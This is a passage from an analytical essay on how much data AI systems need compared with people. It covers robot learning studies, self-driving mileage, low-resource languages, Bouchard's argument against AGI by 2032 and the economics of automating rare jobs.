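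More of the same data eventually stops helping. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a robot's success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160 hours. The remaining failures began when the robot got itself into situations that skilled demonstrators never reach. To learn to recover, it needed people to step in and correct its attempts.

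### Robots that need few examples

Pretraining can greatly reduce the data a robot needs for each new task. *GEN-1*, an April 2026 announcement from the robotics company Generalist, describes a model pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of data from people wearing recording devices. With about one hour of robot data per task, the model averaged 99% success at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. An earlier pretrained model averaged 64%, and a version with no pretraining averaged 19%. The company chose these tasks and reported the results itself, and it says success rates on other tasks are below 99%.

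Half a million hours is about five times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake. That gap is far smaller than the one for text, although the teenager can do much more with her hands.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports that the company's new model, after a single demonstration and no change to its parameters, succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* describes the tasks as simple and says each demonstration lasted 3 to 12 seconds. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's own model enabled a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot.

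The best evidence that a robot can manage without task-specific examples comes from Apple's *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which connected general AI models directly to robots. The model uses camera images, writes code to move the arm, checks the result and tries again. It receives no demonstrations and no ready-made routines for grasping or pushing. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on a real arm, while two models trained specifically for robots succeeded in 49 and 30.

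The comparison somewhat favours Apple's system, which could restart the arm after a collision stopped it, while the other two models could not. Without restarts, Apple's system still succeeded 94 times, far more than either of the other two. But it was slow, averaging 280 seconds per successful trial, including 211 seconds of reasoning. The two trained models averaged 44 and 62 seconds per successful trial.

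Bagherieh and colleagues also let the system practise 42 simulated two-armed tasks. After each round of attempts it could save notes and code, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. Its success rate on new arrangements of the objects rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. A practice run lasted at most 48 attempts, but the researchers did five runs per task and tested the best one, so each task took up to 240 attempts in total.

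One task was to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. The instructions didn't include the rule that the tile had to be the right way up. The system worked out this rule by comparing pictures of a failed attempt and a successful one. After one more correction, every practice attempt succeeded.

These results weaken the idea that each physical skill needs its own large dataset. With the same software, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of attempts on another simulated test, and Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8%. Neither model was trained for that test, so general progress in AI apparently carried over to a field with little data. The tasks were short and mostly took place on a table, and a robot that needs several minutes to move some fruit is still too slow for a busy kitchen.

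### Self-driving cars

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system. Those totals are about 330,000 times and 17 million times the learner's mileage.

Patel puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times or more, even after counting the learner's 16 or so years of physical experience. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total mileage equals about 3,600 times the hours a 16-year-old has been awake, which is within his range. Waymo's equals only about 70 times. But neither total measures how much driving the software needed in order to learn, because much of the mileage comes from cars in everyday use, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

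Knoche attributes much of the gap to the car's computer. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. A small model needs more data to reach a given level, and in his view it eventually stops improving, however much more it drives. Both companies already train their software in simulators that AI models generate, so he doesn't think they lack imagined practice.

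This explanation is plausible but unproven. The Chinchilla formula supports it, but researchers fitted that formula to text. Knoche estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has built such a model, which would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer.

Rare events make driving a data-scarce domain, even for Waymo. Something that happens once in a million miles will have happened only about 200 times in Waymo's 200 million miles. A new driver has probably never encountered it and has to rely on general knowledge of how people and objects behave.

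### Languages with little text

Language models learn best what appears often in their training text. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, models did far worse on facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times. They are likely to have the same problem with programming languages that have few users and human languages that have few written records.

It is easier to improve a model's skill in an obscure programming language than in a human language with few speakers. The programming language has software that runs its programs, so a model can write thousands of them and learn from the errors. A human language has no such automatic check, so a developer has to find speakers to write new text or correct the model's attempts, and there may be only a few hundred speakers.

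Written instructions can replace many examples. Knoche says a leading model can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and pick up a project's conventions within a session. A grammar book and a dictionary might help a model with a human language in the same way, though they can't list every idiom.

A model can also learn how to adapt. The Batch describes a method by Osman Batur İnce and colleagues that lets a language model handle a new kind of data, such as astronomical images, from as few as 32 captioned examples. With 32 examples, the method scored over 215 on a measure of how well its captions matched human ones, compared with 105 for the next-best method. But the system made up for the shortage of examples by first training on tens to hundreds of thousands of captioned pictures, sounds and videos, and it used existing software to process the new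 data.

Small sets of examples work for a similar reason. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 78 examples of software development and research work. It scored 73.5% on a test of such work, about 54% higher than the score of a model trained on 10,000 other examples. The 78 examples were full records of jobs, averaging 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. The team selected them carefully, drawing some from a pool of several thousand. The result shows that a few good examples can draw out abilities a model largely has already, but not that they can create those abilities from nothing.

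### Bouchard's case against early AGI

In late 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, because almost every job and situation keeps changing.
2. AI systems need thousands of times as much data as people.
3. More data and computing power can't make up for this. Most skills have no equivalent of the internet's supply of text, and computing runs into physical limits.
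4. AGI therefore depends on advances in basic research, and there is no particular reason to expect these soon.

For the second step, Bouchard relies on AlphaStar, crediting it with 60,000 years of play and a human professional with a deliberately generous 23 years, a ratio of more than 2,500. Knoche's estimate of 13,300 years for AlphaStar would reduce the ratio to a little under 600, which is still large. But AlphaStar learned one game without wider knowledge to build on. Models that start with such knowledge can now learn some new tasks from very few attempts, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 and Apple's system did with the mahjong tile. The premise remains plausible for learning from scratch but no longer holds for every new task.

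On physical limits, Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that expanding reinforcement learning for language models by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This limit matters only if progress requires the same methods on a larger scale. Bouchard also says that AI can't learn from video in anything like the way it learns from text. That claim was too strong even at the time, because Dreamer 4 had already learned to predict Minecraft mostly from video that came without a record of the player's actions.

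Bouchard also claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. That claim is now out of date, because AI models produced new results in mathematics in 2026. But models can easily get practice in mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about whether they can produce new ideas in psychotherapy or management.

The argument's final step is weak, because not knowing how to solve a problem is different from knowing that the solution is far off. A commenter on Knoche's post accepts that a breakthrough may still be missing but notes that someone could find it at any time. Companies could then scale it up within a year, as they did with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks during 2025. A shortage of examples is therefore a better reason to be uncertain about when AGI will arrive than to be nearly certain that it won't arrive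 by 2032.

### Train once, copy many times

Even if AI never learns as efficiently as people, it could replace a lot of their work. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train this person, because they would be old by the time they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model this way because it can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

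Poor sample efficiency protects rare jobs from automation much better than common ones. Suppose collecting the data for a job and training a model to do it costs $500 million, and running the model costs almost nothing. If a million people do the job for $50,000 a year each, their wages total $50 billion a year, and the investment pays for itself in about four days. If only 50 people do it, their wages total $2.5 million a year, and the investment takes 200 years to pay off.

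Knoche's two conditions for work that stays human are that automating it costs more than the wages saved and that it changes faster than a model can adapt. The first alone would be enough to stop a company from automating a job today. The second makes the protection more lasting, because even if data and computing get cheaper, the model will still be out of date.

Psychotherapy doesn't clearly meet either condition. Many people work as therapists, so a company could buy recordings of sessions if enough patients agreed. Someone who manages a unique ten-year project is better protected, because no amount of money can produce hundreds of similar projects to learn from. But the manager hasn't seen hundreds either. If a model can reason from general knowledge as well as the manager does, the lack of examples no longer protects the job.

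Byrnes and another participant in an online discussion disagreed about how often developers will need special data. For running a restaurant, Byrnes expects people who focus on language models to propose collecting emails and files from many successful owners or building a simulated restaurant. No human owner learned the trade that way, and the data may be slow or impossible to get. The other participant thought a sufficiently capable AI probably wouldn't need such a project, and added that people would also benefit from making their own training material, especially if they could learn something once and copy it to everyone. Apple's experiment gives this some support. Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, succeeded in 19.8% of the robot tasks with notes from its own practice and 42.7% with notes that Opus 5.5 had written.

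Patel expects AI to affect office jobs differently, because some consist mostly of common tasks that developers can train AI for in advance, while others bring unfamiliar problems every day. He puts software engineering in the second group and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will complement their work.

### Could AI research remove the limit?

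Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. He asks whether systems that lack human-level sample efficiency could make the discoveries needed to achieve it. He leaves the question open and criticises both those who dismiss the idea and those who assume it will lead straight to a godlike AI.

AI researchers can learn from many small experiments but few large ones. They can test a new training method on a small model and get a score within hours, so an automated system could try thousands of variations. The slowrun benchmark, with its fixed set of 100 million tokens, allows this kind of search. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a full-sized test takes weeks or months and a lot of hardware. Bouchard doubts that automated researchers could cope, because research changes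 more than almost any other job.

If they succeeded, unrecorded and short-lived examples would be much less of a problem, since a few dozen therapy sessions or fraud cases might be enough. Examples that take a long time to produce would still limit them. An AI that learned as much as possible from every clinical trial would need fewer trials, but it would still wait five years for the result of a five-year trial.
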